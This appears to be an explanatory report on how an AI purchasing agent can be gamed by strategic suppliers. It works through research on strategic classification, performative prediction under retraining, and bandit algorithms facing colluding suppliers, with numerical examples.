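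Credit scoring provides some evidence that defenses against gaming burden groups unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its minimum score to guard against gaming therefore widens the gap between what the two groups must do to qualify. The researchers used real scores but made assumptions about how hard it is for borrowers to raise them.

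### Why not ignore anything that suppliers can fake?

A simpler defence is to give little weight to features that are easy to fake. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict a page's quality, but likes are so easy to inflate that a rule designed to withstand gaming will mostly ignore them.

An agent that ignores features suppliers can change may lose useful information. After the first badly run bracket firm automated its replies, the agent still got 12 more good deliveries per hundred by choosing firms that replied quickly than by choosing at random.

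Hardt and colleagues faced a similar problem with spam. They used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Their rule weighted each feature by how much they assumed a spammer would lose by changing it. Links got a large weight because a spammer who removes one may lose the point of the message. Word count got a tenth of that weight because a spammer can change a message's length without losing anything. The researchers then mixed in weights from an ordinary classifier, trained to predict spam without accounting for gaming. The mixture was more accurate across a wide range of settings. Mixing changed every weight, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the features that are easy to change, but the result suggests that a rule based only on what spammers would lose sacrifices too much accuracy.

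How much weight a fakeable feature deserves depends on how many suppliers are actually faking it, which the agent has to estimate.

### Rewarding real work

In the examples so far, suppliers change only their appearance. If suppliers earn some of their points by doing better work, it may not be desirable to stop them from reacting to the scoring rule. The agent then needs a rule that makes better work the easiest way to win.

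Kleinberg and Raghavan model a candidate who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the resulting features. Suppose the agent scores bracket suppliers on sample parts and customer references, and an hour of a supplier's time earns the following points.

| Hour spent on | Sample points | Reference points | Score if only samples count | Score if both count equally |
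|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better production | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Polishing the samples | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Courting the referees | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If the agent scores only samples, a supplier will spend its time polishing them. If samples get between one third and two thirds of the weight and the other feature gets the rest, the supplier gains most by improving production.

Now suppose each trick yields 5 points an hour. A supplier that moves an hour from production and splits it between the two tricks gains 2.5 points on each feature, instead of 2. No weighting can make production the better choice, because the supplier can score higher on both features by doing less real work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if such a swap exists, no rule that rewards higher features will produce the effort the evaluator wants. If none exists, a simple weighted sum is enough. They also warn against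 rules whose scores nobody can influence. An agent that judged suppliers by their founding year would be hard to game, but it would give them no reason to improve.

To fill in such a table, the agent has to know what makes brackets better. Suppliers that spend more on maintenance may have fewer defects because maintenance prevents them, or because firms with few defects have more money left for maintenance. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement can also tell which explanation is true. If suppliers can change only their maintenance spending, a rule can reduce defects only if maintenance prevents them. A designer who finds such a rule, or correctly reports that none exists, has therefore also determined which way the influence runs.

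Past data generally can't show the direction of causation. The principal can find out with an experiment, by paying for extra maintenance at randomly chosen suppliers and seeing whether their defects fall.

A badly chosen rule can even reduce quality. Miller and colleagues give an example that fits a buyer who looks only at reviews, where investment drives quality and quality drives reviews. Let *a* be the change a supplier makes to its investment and *b* the change it makes to its reviews, at a cost of

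½(*pa*² + 2*qab* + *rb*²), with *pr* − *q*² = 1.

The supplier's best response is *a* = −*q* and *b* = *p*, so its quality changes by −*q*. If *q* is negative, making both changes together costs less than making them separately, and quality rises. If *q* is zero, the supplier works only on its reviews, and quality stays the same. If *q* is positive, perhaps because both jobs need the same staff, the supplier cuts its investment to focus on reviews, and quality falls.

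Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that when part of the reaction is real improvement, the best bar lies somewhere between the naive bar and the fully strategic bar used for pure faking (70 and 90 in the example). They also find that a buyer who can't work out the best bar does better with the strategic bar than the naive one. That's because suppliers that react do just enough to reach the bar, and a supplier at the naive bar is as likely to be bad as good. But they assume that a supplier that moves from 60 to 80 becomes as reliable as one that was at 80 all along. That may be reasonable for staff training, but it clearly fails for automatic replies.

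### When a simple rule can no longer be learned

An agent usually learns its rule from examples, but suppliers' reactions can make that impossible. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that rules in the class can accept and reject in every possible combination. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can find a nearly best rule from a limited number of examples, but if it is infinite, no number of examples is enough to guarantee that.

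Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct a class with a VC dimension of 1, about as simple as a class can be, that becomes unlearnable once candidates can move a short distance. A small version of it works like this:

- Take the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and make one rule for each group of them. The rule for the group {1, 3} has the code 0.101, with a 1 in the first and third decimal places, and accepts only the scores 1.101 and 3.101. The rule for {2} has the code 0.01 and accepts only 2.01.
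- Every group has its own code, so no two rules ever accept the same score. That keeps the VC dimension at 1. To produce every pattern on two suppliers, the class would need one rule that accepts both and another that accepts only the first, and these would share a score.
- Now let suppliers shift their scores by up to a third, and put three of them at 1.333, 2.333 and 3.333. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the first can move to 1.101 and the third to 3.101, but the second can't reach an accepted score. Each of the eight groups gets exactly its own members accepted, so the class now produces every pattern on three suppliers.

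The same construction works for any number of suppliers. Filmus and colleagues combine these classes into a single class whose VC dimension is 1 when nobody moves but infinite when suppliers can move a fixed distance, however small.

No sensible buyer would use a rule that accepts 1.101 and rejects 1.102. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the changes suppliers can make. Such formulas cover weighted sums, many decision trees and common kinds of neural networks, along with most standard measures of distance. The number of examples the agent needs then depends on how complex the formulas are.

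An agent that scores suppliers with a weighted sum can still learn when suppliers change their features, though it may need more data than if the features stayed fixed. This guarantee is probably of little practical use for a large language model, because a formula describing one would have billions of parameters.

### How well the model fits an AI buyer

The standard model assumes that the agent knows how much it costs suppliers to fake features, that suppliers know the agent's rule, and that the agent and each supplier interact only once. Each assumption is doubtful when the buyer is an AI system.

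The agent doesn't need to know the costs exactly. In their spam experiment, Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave their method the wrong costs, and it still beat an ordinary classifier, even when spammers gamed only a little. A sudden change in costs is more dangerous. If new software halves the price of a faked point, a supplier can add 40 points for what 20 used to cost. The bar of 90 then lets in suppliers with a true score of 50. The correct bar would be 110, but the scale ends at 100. Doubling the value of the contract has the same effect. A bar that worked last year may be too low now, and no bar will work for features that become almost free to fake, as reply speed did.

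Suppliers rarely see the rule an agent uses to score them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) lists several reasons why people may not know how a system judges them: the rule may be too complex or proprietary, or they may misperceive it. A supplier that guesses wrong may fake a feature that doesn't affect its score, or spend more than necessary to raise its score.

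This ignorance tends not to last. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. The researchers suggest starting at the naive bar and raising it gradually as candidates learn, from 70 towards 90 in the example. Honest suppliers then don't have to meet a higher bar before gaming has started.

When the buyer is a language model, a supplier that tests the public model may know the agent's scoring rule better than the principal does, because the principal sees only its own purchases. In the standard model of this problem, the agent moves first and picks its rule with the suppliers' reactions in mind. A principal that has never measured its agent's preferences can't choose a rule this way.

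Repeated dealings can help the principal. In a single encounter, a supplier that can fake a point more cheaply than it can earn one will always fake. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study candidates who face a series of tests, where passing moves them up to a harder level with a larger reward and failing moves them down. Real skill fades slowly, while a faked point lasts for only one test. If a real point costs *c*<sup>+</sup> and a share γ of it survives until the next test, the candidate saves γ*c*<sup>+</sup> next time. With future money worth β times as much as present money, the long-run cost of a real point is

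(1 − βγ)*c*<sup>+</sup>.

Suppose a real point costs 4 and a faked one costs 1. If β is 0.95 and 90% of the skill survives (γ = 0.9), the real point's long-run cost is 0.58, so honest work can be the better choice. If only half of the skill survives (γ = 0.5), the long-run cost is 2.1, and the candidate will never choose to improve, however the tests are designed.

The bars also have to be set at the right height, because a bar that is too high leads candidates to fake their way over it or give up. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a well-designed series of bars can bring candidates to any level through honest work alone. A buyer could imitate this with trial orders, then regular orders, then a long contract. But the paper also shows that under some rules, completely unqualified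 candidates can reach very high levels by faking.

In these models, honest work has an advantage because fakes expire. A supplier that polishes one sample has to polish the next one too, but a bought review can stay on a page for years, and an automatic reply service keeps answering as long as the supplier pays a small fee. If a fake lasts as long as real skill, the same discount applies to both, and suppliers will again choose the cheaper one. An agent that wants its repeat orders to reward good work should therefore favour signals that suppliers have to produce afresh each time.

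## What happens when the agent retrains on results its own choices produced?

The buyer who raised the bar from 70 to 90 had to know in advance how suppliers would react. Operators of most learning systems simply refit the model to newer data and redeploy it when its predictions become less accurate. But the agent's own choices helped produce that data. If it sends a supplier more orders, the supplier's work may change, and the next refit will change the orders again.

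*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop its standard mathematical form. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, but the theory also covers suppliers that change for reasons other than gaming the agent, such as having too much work.

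Let *θ* stand for the agent's rule. The distribution map, *D*(*θ*), gives the data that the agent will see once it uses that rule. The performative risk is the rule's average loss on the data it produces:

PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> [ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single case *Z*. Changing *θ* changes both the loss and the data. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

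### An agent that orders too much

Suppose an agent orders a quantity *q* from one supplier and earns *qz* − *q*²/2, where *z* is the quality of the goods and *q*²/2 is the cost of handling them. The supplier takes less care as orders grow, so *z* = 6 − 0.5*q*. The agent doesn't know this. It assumes quality will stay at its last level, in which case its best order is *q* = *z*. At first it has only a sample of quality 6, so it orders 6.

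| Retraining | Order | Quality delivered | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Fourth | 3.75 | 4.13 | 8.44 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An agent that accounted for the supplier's reaction would replace *z* with 6 − 0.5*q*. Its payoff would then be 6*q* − *q*², which reaches its maximum of 9 at an order of 3. The retrained agent also orders 3 in the second round, but after observing quality of 4.5, it raises its order to 4.5. It predicts a payoff of about 10.1 from that order but earns 6.75.

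### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data do not react too strongly. Their condition uses three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | How far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit | 0.5 |
| Curvature, γ | How sharply the loss rises as the agent moves away from its best choice | 1 |
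| Smoothness, β | How much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the rule changes by one unit (lower is smoother) | 1 |

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable rule, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. Strong curvature (a high γ) limits how far the agent's choice moves when the data shift, while a high β means even a small shift can move it a long way. In the example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to 4.

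Now suppose the supplier reacts more strongly, with *z* = 6 − 1.2*q*. The agent orders 6 and gets quality of −1.2, which means the goods cause net harm, so it next orders nothing. The supplier then sends another sample of quality 6, and the agent orders 6 again. Its orders alternate between 6 and 0 forever, and it loses 25.2 on each order of 6. An order of about 2.73 would be stable, but retraining can't reach it because each round multiplies any distance from that order by 1.2.

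Perdomo and colleagues show that their condition cannot be relaxed in general. If the loss has no curvature, even a very small reaction to the agent's predictions can cause endless swings. If the reaction jumps suddenly, there may be no stable rule. For example, a supplier might slack off whenever the agent gives it at least a 50% chance of delivering well, and work hard otherwise. Retraining then flips the agent's estimate between 0% and 100%, and each estimate proves wrong.

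One remedy is to keep old results. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on earlier snapshots of the data as well as the newest one reaches a stable rule in a broader class of problems. In the example with the stronger reaction, an agent that ordered the average of all the qualities it had seen would order 6, 2.4, 2.64 and 2.69, and settle near 2.73. However, pooling old data also kept the bracket buyer favoring fast replies, so this remedy may make an agent slow to drop an outdated lesson.

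### Why a stable rule can serve the principal badly

In the first ordering example, the agent settles on an order of 4 and earns 8, when it could have earned 9. It can't tell this from its latest results, because it expected quality of 4 and got it. If it calculates what an order of 3 would have earned, its estimate is only 7.5, because the calculation leaves out the better quality that a smaller order would have brought.

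The loss here is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal rules lie close together when the reaction is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the only stable rule can also be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. Its counterexample has the same formula as the ordering problem, except that the supplier improves with practice. Suppose an order of *q* brings quality of 0.6*q*, and the agent can order up to 10. An order of 10 brings quality of 6 and a payoff of 10. The agent sees the 6, cuts its order to 6, and gets quality of 3.6. Its next orders are 3.6 and 2.16, and they keep shrinking towards zero, where the payoff is also zero. The convergence theorem applies because the sensitivity is 0.6, so retraining reliably ends a profitable relationship.

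Stability is still attractive because it is easy to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an agent can show a rule is stable using only that rule and the data it produces. To show that the rule is optimal, the agent must compare it with every other rule, each on the data that rule would produce.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose estimating the reaction first, then using the estimate to choose the best rule. In the first ordering example, two old log entries are enough for the estimate. An order of 6 brought a quality of 3 and an order of 3 brought 4.5, so each extra unit lowers quality by half a point. The agent can then calculate that it should order 3. Real deliveries also vary for reasons unrelated to the order, so the agent would need many more entries at different order sizes, and these are hard to get once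 it has settled on one size.

### Who moves first when both sides adapt?

The supplier in these examples reacts before the agent retrains, but in practice the agent may be faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes ride-hailing drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then return. Because the algorithm updates faster than the drivers change their behaviour, they can plan for its response.

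Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader, because the faster side has finished reacting by the time the slower side looks at the results of its last move. An agent that can retrain at any speed can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

Leading isn't always better. Suppose the supplier in the first ordering example earns 4 on each unit, gains 6*z* from its reputation with other customers, and spends *z*²/2 + 0.5*qz* on quality. For a given order *q*, its most profitable quality is 6 − 0.5*q*, as before. But if the agent retrains quickly, the supplier can learn that quality of *z* always brings an order of *z*, and it then does best by delivering quality of 5.

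| Who anticipates the other | Order | Quality | Agent's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Agent | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 22.1 |
| Supplier | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |

Both sides do best when the supplier leads, because it has a reason to earn larger orders. This result depends on how much the supplier values those orders. If the supplier earned only 1 per unit, it would deliver quality of 3.5, and the agent would earn about 6.1, which is less than the agent earns when it leads.

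Zrnic and colleagues find a similar advantage when suppliers inflate a feature. Suppose that in one of their models, a linear regression, suppliers can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the agent leads, they inflate it by the full 2, and the agent anticipates this by giving the feature a fifth of its honest weight. If the suppliers lead, they inflate it by only 1, because the agent then cuts the weight by only half. Their scores rise by 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the agent's avoidable error falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The regression has no constant term, which could cancel out a shift that all suppliers make equally, so the result may not hold for a buyer whose model includes one.

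An agent that does better as the leader gains by updating slowly, but only if it also tries different orders and gives the supplier time to adjust to each one. If it just refits once a year, it will still end up ordering 4. Once the supplier has adjusted, an order of 4.2 earns 7.56 and an order of 3.8 earns 8.36, so the agent should order less. The slow decision-maker in Zrnic and colleagues' proof works this way, testing small random changes to its rule.

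Slow updates also help against a patient supplier that would accept a loss now to teach the agent something false. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a learner that waits *D* rounds before using a result. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the supplier, and it values next round's money at *w* times this round's. It will then never give up more than

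*w<sup>D</sup>* / (1 − *w*)

in any round to influence what the agent learns. With *w* = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds brings this down to about 0.05. With *w* = 0.99, the same protection takes about 760 rounds. A shop that places hundreds of orders a day could afford either delay, but a manufacturer that orders brackets once a week would spend the first 50 weeks without learning anything from its deliveries.

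### Which signals survive retraining

The convergence theorem covers cases where reactions to the model are weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies the case where the model influences the results more than anything else does. He assumes that part of each result, the stable signal, does not depend on the model.

Suppose an agent gives its easiest orders to the suppliers it rates highly, so that a supplier's result is 10% its own quality and 90% the agent's prediction. Supplier A has a true quality of 6 and supplier B has 4, but the agent starts by predicting 3 for A and 7 for B. Each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error in each prediction. After 11 rounds the agent ranks A above B, and its predictions gradually approach 6 and 4.

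If the prediction has a weight of 1.5 instead of 0.9, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. With the right penalty, the predictions shrink by half at each refit and settle at 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. These numbers are far too low, but they rank A and B correctly. That is enough for an agent that only chooses between them, but not for one that also decides how much to pay.

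A penalty can also help in the ordering problem. With the stronger reaction of 1.2, an agent that always orders half the quality it last saw will settle at 1.875 and earn about 5.27, compared with a maximum of 5.29. But the agent would have to know roughly how strong the reaction is to choose such a good penalty.

Hardt's result is good news for a buyer whose suppliers differ in some lasting way. It is less reassuring when suppliers can change what a feature means, as the badly run bracket firms did when they automated their replies. The result also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, even if the model makes some kinds very rare. An agent that stops buying from a supplier breaks this assumption because it removes that supplier's cases from the data.

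### Suppliers the agent no longer tries

An agent learns how a delivery turned out only if it placed the order. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting into it. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) studies the problem when the candidates also adapt to the decision rule. A lender's later data may likewise include only the loans its model approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*.

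Some of the agent's mistakes become permanent because it stops collecting the results that would correct them. Suppose an agent gives each new supplier five trial orders and keeps it only if its success rate beats the 75% of an established rival. A supplier that delivers well 90% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing on two or more of the five. The agent then drops it and never sees the later deliveries that would have raised its average. A supplier that delivers well only 60% of the time has about a 34% chance of passing, but its later orders will probably reveal its lower success rate. Retraining therefore corrects the agent's overestimates of suppliers, but never the underestimates that led it to drop them.

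The ordering agent that swung between 6 and 0 could get stuck in the same way. It returned to the supplier only because of the new sample. Without one, its last record would show terrible quality, and it would never order again, even though ordering about 1.8 would earn 5.3 every time.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, measured how much a firm gives up when its hiring model keeps trying uncertain options. They used records from a Fortune 500 firm that had interviewed only 2,617 of its first 48,719 applicants and so had no data on how the others would have done. One model chose the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. Another added a bonus for applicants who differed from those in its data. Both retrained after every 100 applicants. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the first model's choices and 27% of the second's,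 compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. The bonus lowered the estimated hiring rate by about five percentage points over the whole period, although the two models performed about equally well by the end.

The bonus helped the model adapt when applicants changed. In a simulation, Li and colleagues steadily improved one group of applicants until the firm would hire all of them. The model with the bonus soon detected the improvement. The other model also retrained on its own results but took much longer, because it rarely picked anyone from that group. The difference was greatest for groups that the models had seldom chosen before. A buyer that never tries its rejected suppliers could likewise be slow to learn that one of them has bought better machines.

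### Changing suppliers while learning about them

Trying more suppliers gives the agent more data, but its choices also change the suppliers it is learning about. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on one group works on a wider population when people react to its predictions. The paper proves limits on the error that loosen as the share of people who react grows. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. Similarly, a buyer's current suppliers might confirm its predictions while the suppliers it approaches next do not.

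Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the problem with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816, or about 3%, had at least one change in their records within two weeks. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigns people to job training. They calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the training data by no more than 0.30, on a scale where always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.69. Only 0.01 of that limit comes from the size of the sample, so collecting more records of the same kind would barely lower it. The other 0.29 comes from the 3% whose records changed. The calculation assumes the worst about how people react, so the actual gap could be much smaller.

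If nobody knows how people will react to a model, the first version, trained before anyone reacted, has the best performance guarantee on new cases. The usual habit of retraining on whatever comes in gives a weaker guarantee, though the later data are still useful for estimating how many people react. A buyer could therefore keep its original scoring model for suppliers it has never dealt with, and use later deliveries to measure how much suppliers change once they have its business. The original model will still go out of date if the market changes for other reasons, such as a new production method, and the buyer would have to retrain despite the weaker guarantee.

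## What happens when suppliers control the results the agent learns from?

In the ordering examples, a supplier's quality depended on the size of the order. A supplier can also choose how good to make each delivery. It can use thinner steel for one batch and keep the savings, then send a perfect batch when it is about to lose the account. The agent's log then shows the quality the supplier chose to deliver rather than the quality it was capable of.

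Researchers usually study this problem with bandit algorithms, whose full name, multi-armed bandit, comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Three popular ones differ in how they decide when to try a supplier other than the current favourite:

- Epsilon-greedy buys from the supplier with the best average, but picks one at random for a small share of orders.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each supplier's average and picks the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent places more orders with that supplier.
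- Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each supplier at random, based on its record, and picks the highest draw.

All three assume that a supplier's results vary around a fixed average. Other algorithms, such as EXP3, keep regret low for any sequence of results, even one that an opponent picks. But Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* that these algorithms can still leave the principal with almost nothing when suppliers manipulate their results.

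### Two suppliers that stop competing

In the model, the chosen supplier creates some value between 0 and 1, passes part of it to the principal and keeps the rest. The principal sees only the part it receives. This could describe a contractor whose costs the buyer can't check, or a seller deciding how large a discount to give.

Suppose an agent using EXP3 chooses between supplier A, which always creates a value of 1, and supplier B, which always creates 0.8. If the suppliers compete, A can win nearly every order by passing on slightly more than 0.8 to the agent. If neither passes on any value, the agent has no reason to prefer either and splits its orders about evenly.

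| Average per round | A keeps | B keeps | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A outbids B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both pass on nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both suppliers do better by sharing the orders. The agent has no regret, because buying only from A or only from B would also have earned nothing on this record, so EXP3 still meets its guarantee.

Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm with low regret against arbitrary results, there is a set of suppliers with an approximate Nash equilibrium in which the principal's average earnings per order shrink towards zero as the number of orders grows. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no supplier can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

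### How suppliers keep the split even

A supplier might be tempted to pass on a little value to the agent and take all the orders. If suppliers can see what their rivals pass on, a simple threat prevents this. Each supplier passes on nothing until a rival passes on something, and from then on passes on everything. A low-regret agent moves to whichever supplier passes on more, so a supplier that breaks the arrangement soon has to give up all its profit to keep winning orders.

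The arrangement can work even if suppliers see only which supplier wins each order. With two suppliers, the one that has had fewer orders and is less likely to get the next one offers a tiny payment, while the other offers nothing. A low-regret agent can't ignore these payments for long, so it moves back towards splitting orders evenly. If a supplier still falls too far behind on orders, it starts passing on its full value. This strategy requires suppliers to know the agent's algorithm well enough to calculate its next choice.

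The proof applies only to very long relationships. For two suppliers and an algorithm with a regret of about √(*T* ln *T*) over *T* orders, its formulas limit the principal to about 0.06 per order over a million orders. Over 1,000 orders, the same formulas imply that a supplier would retaliate only after falling 1,730 orders behind, which is impossible. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a manufacturer that buys brackets once a week, although its suppliers might collude in some cruder way.

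The best supplier must also earn more from an even split than from competing. Among *n* suppliers, A would earn 1/*n* per round from sharing and 0.2 from outbidding B. It gains from sharing with up to three others, breaks even with four and prefers to compete with five or more. Two suppliers can avoid this problem by giving the better one more than half of the orders. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether larger groups can do the same.

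Suppliers that see only part of the history can fill the gaps by messaging each other. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) proves that a network of such suppliers can reach a similar even split. If a supplier lies in its messages and shifts enough orders to matter, the others start competing, and then even the best supplier earns no more than its share of the split.

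The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but not that every equilibrium is bad or that suppliers will find this one. Braverman and colleagues say they don't know whether a low-regret algorithm could also have an equilibrium in which the principal earns a good return.

Hiding the agent's choices may help. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies suppliers that know only their own orders and so can't coordinate on a split. These suppliers want many orders for little effort, and can raise or lower the quality of a delivery. If everyone knows what top performance looks like and enough suppliers can reach it, the principal gets close to top performance in every equilibrium under UCB or epsilon-greedy. If top performance is worth 1, three top suppliers are enough when their work averages 0.8 without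 extra effort, and five are enough when it averages 0.5. A private company can usually keep its orders secret, but a government that publishes its contracts can't.

### Paying the second-best price

Braverman and colleagues also propose a remedy, which borrows from the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It works as follows:

1. The agent places one order with each supplier. Whatever a supplier passes on counts as its claim about its average value.
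2. The agent picks the supplier with the highest claim and tells it the second-highest claim.
3. For nearly all the remaining orders, it buys from this supplier and demands the second-highest claim each time. If the supplier ever passes on a different amount, the agent stops buying from it. If it always complies, it gets one more order and can keep the full value.
4. Every other supplier gets one order on which it can keep everything.
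5. Finally, each supplier gets a few more such free orders as a reward for an accurate claim. A claim of *w* earns *k* + ln(*w*) of them, where *k* is a constant and a lottery settles any fraction.

The last step makes honesty the best policy. A supplier whose true average is *μ* pays *w* when it makes its claim, and its free orders are worth *μ* each. Apart from constants, it earns

*μ* ln(*w*) − *w*,

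which is highest when *w* = *μ*. The winner has no reason to understate its value either, because its rival's claim sets the price.

In the example, A claims 1, B claims 0.8, and A then passes on 0.8 per order. Over 1,000 orders, the principal gets about 795, roughly what competition would have given it, but suppliers acting alone no longer have a reason to hold back.

Suppliers might still cheat by acting together. If B claims 0.6 instead of 0.8, B loses only about 0.03, but A saves 0.2 on each of about 990 orders, or nearly 200 in total. So A could pay B to make a low claim, and the agent would have to detect the arrangement some other way.

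The principal gets the second-best supplier's value because the best supplier can always pretend to be only slightly better than its rival. Suppose supplier B is worth 0.5, supplier A is worth 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1, and the agent wants at least half of the difference between them in every case. The agent has to reward higher claims with more orders to stop a more valuable A from imitating a less valuable one. By the calculation in Braverman and colleagues' proof, A would need at least 50%, 75%, 92% and 104% of the orders in the four cases. No supplier can receive more than 100%, so no such scheme exists. The same argument rules out guaranteeing any fixed share of the difference, however small.

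Some suppliers may be honest and pass on all the value they create. A modified version of the scheme gives the principal the higher of the best honest supplier's value and the second-best strategic supplier's value, and the principal doesn't need to know which suppliers are honest. If an honest supplier worth 0.9 joined A and B, the principal would get about 0.9 per order in the long run.

The scheme fails if quality changes later, because the agent does all its learning at the start. If B buys a better machine and its value rises to 0.95, the agent keeps asking A for 0.8 and never learns that B has improved. If A's value falls to 0.7, A will stop paying 0.8, and the scheme includes no way to find a replacement. Braverman and colleagues would like the agent to keep learning throughout, but they warn that this seems to make collusion possible again.

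Dropping a supplier after one bad result is also risky when suppliers make honest mistakes. Esmaeili and colleagues show that such a scheme can lose the principal almost all of its earnings even if every supplier is honest, because each one eventually slips. If the chance of a slip is 1% per order, a supplier has only a 37% chance of completing 100 orders without being dropped. They suggest using the auction only to learn what the second-best supplier can achieve, then choosing suppliers with an algorithm such as UCB. In equilibrium, the principal gets the second-best supplier's top performance. If suppliers behave unpredictably, it still gets at least the best honest supplier's average performance.

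### Bonuses for honest results

Braverman and colleagues' scheme may require a supplier to pass on more than it earned from an order, which is often impossible. For example, an online store can hide a sale from an advertiser but can't invent one. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) presents a scheme for suppliers that can never pass on more than they receive.

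The agent first buys from all suppliers in turn and drops any whose results are clearly worse than the best supplier's. It then buys only from the last one left, as long as that supplier keeps passing on about as much value as the second-best did. At the end, the winner gets back the difference between what it passed on and the second-best supplier's average. The losers also get a bonus, which is larger the closer they came to winning. A supplier that holds back value gets dropped sooner and loses part of its bonus, so its best strategy is to pass on everything, whatever the others do.

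In the example, A would pass on 1 per order and get back about 0.2, so the principal would again end up with 0.8. The scheme reaches this level faster than the earlier one does when suppliers can't go into debt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over a million orders is about 1,000 instead of 10,000.

The bonuses may cost too much for a small buyer. By the paper's formula, B's bonus for losing would be about 1,100 over a million orders, which is trivial. It would be about 550 over 1,000 orders, or more than two-thirds of the 800 the principal hopes to earn. The suppliers also have to trust the principal to pay them at the end.

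### When suppliers can distort only so much

The standard algorithms do much better if suppliers can distort their results only to a limited extent. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies suppliers that want as many orders as possible and have a fixed budget for making their results look better. For example, a restaurant might give out free desserts to improve its ratings, but it can't do so forever.

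Suppose the best supplier's results average 10 and a rival's average 8, and the rival has a budget of 100. If it spends the whole budget on its first order, that result looks like 108. After 50 orders, the boost adds only 2 to the rival's average, which then equals the best supplier's and falls below it with further orders. The rival wins roughly 50 orders it didn't deserve, and the principal loses 2 on each, or about 100 in total.

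Feng and colleagues prove that for the learning algorithms UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling, the agent's loss from manipulation grows at most in proportion to the suppliers' total budget, on top of what the agent would lose anyway while learning. They also prove that a supplier's best strategy against UCB is to spend its whole budget at the first opportunity. When ratings have a maximum, such as five stars, the supplier instead does best by raising every rating to the maximum until the budget runs out. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with suppliers whose results averaged 5, 8 and 10, the loss rose roughly in line with the budget, and Thompson sampling lost the least.

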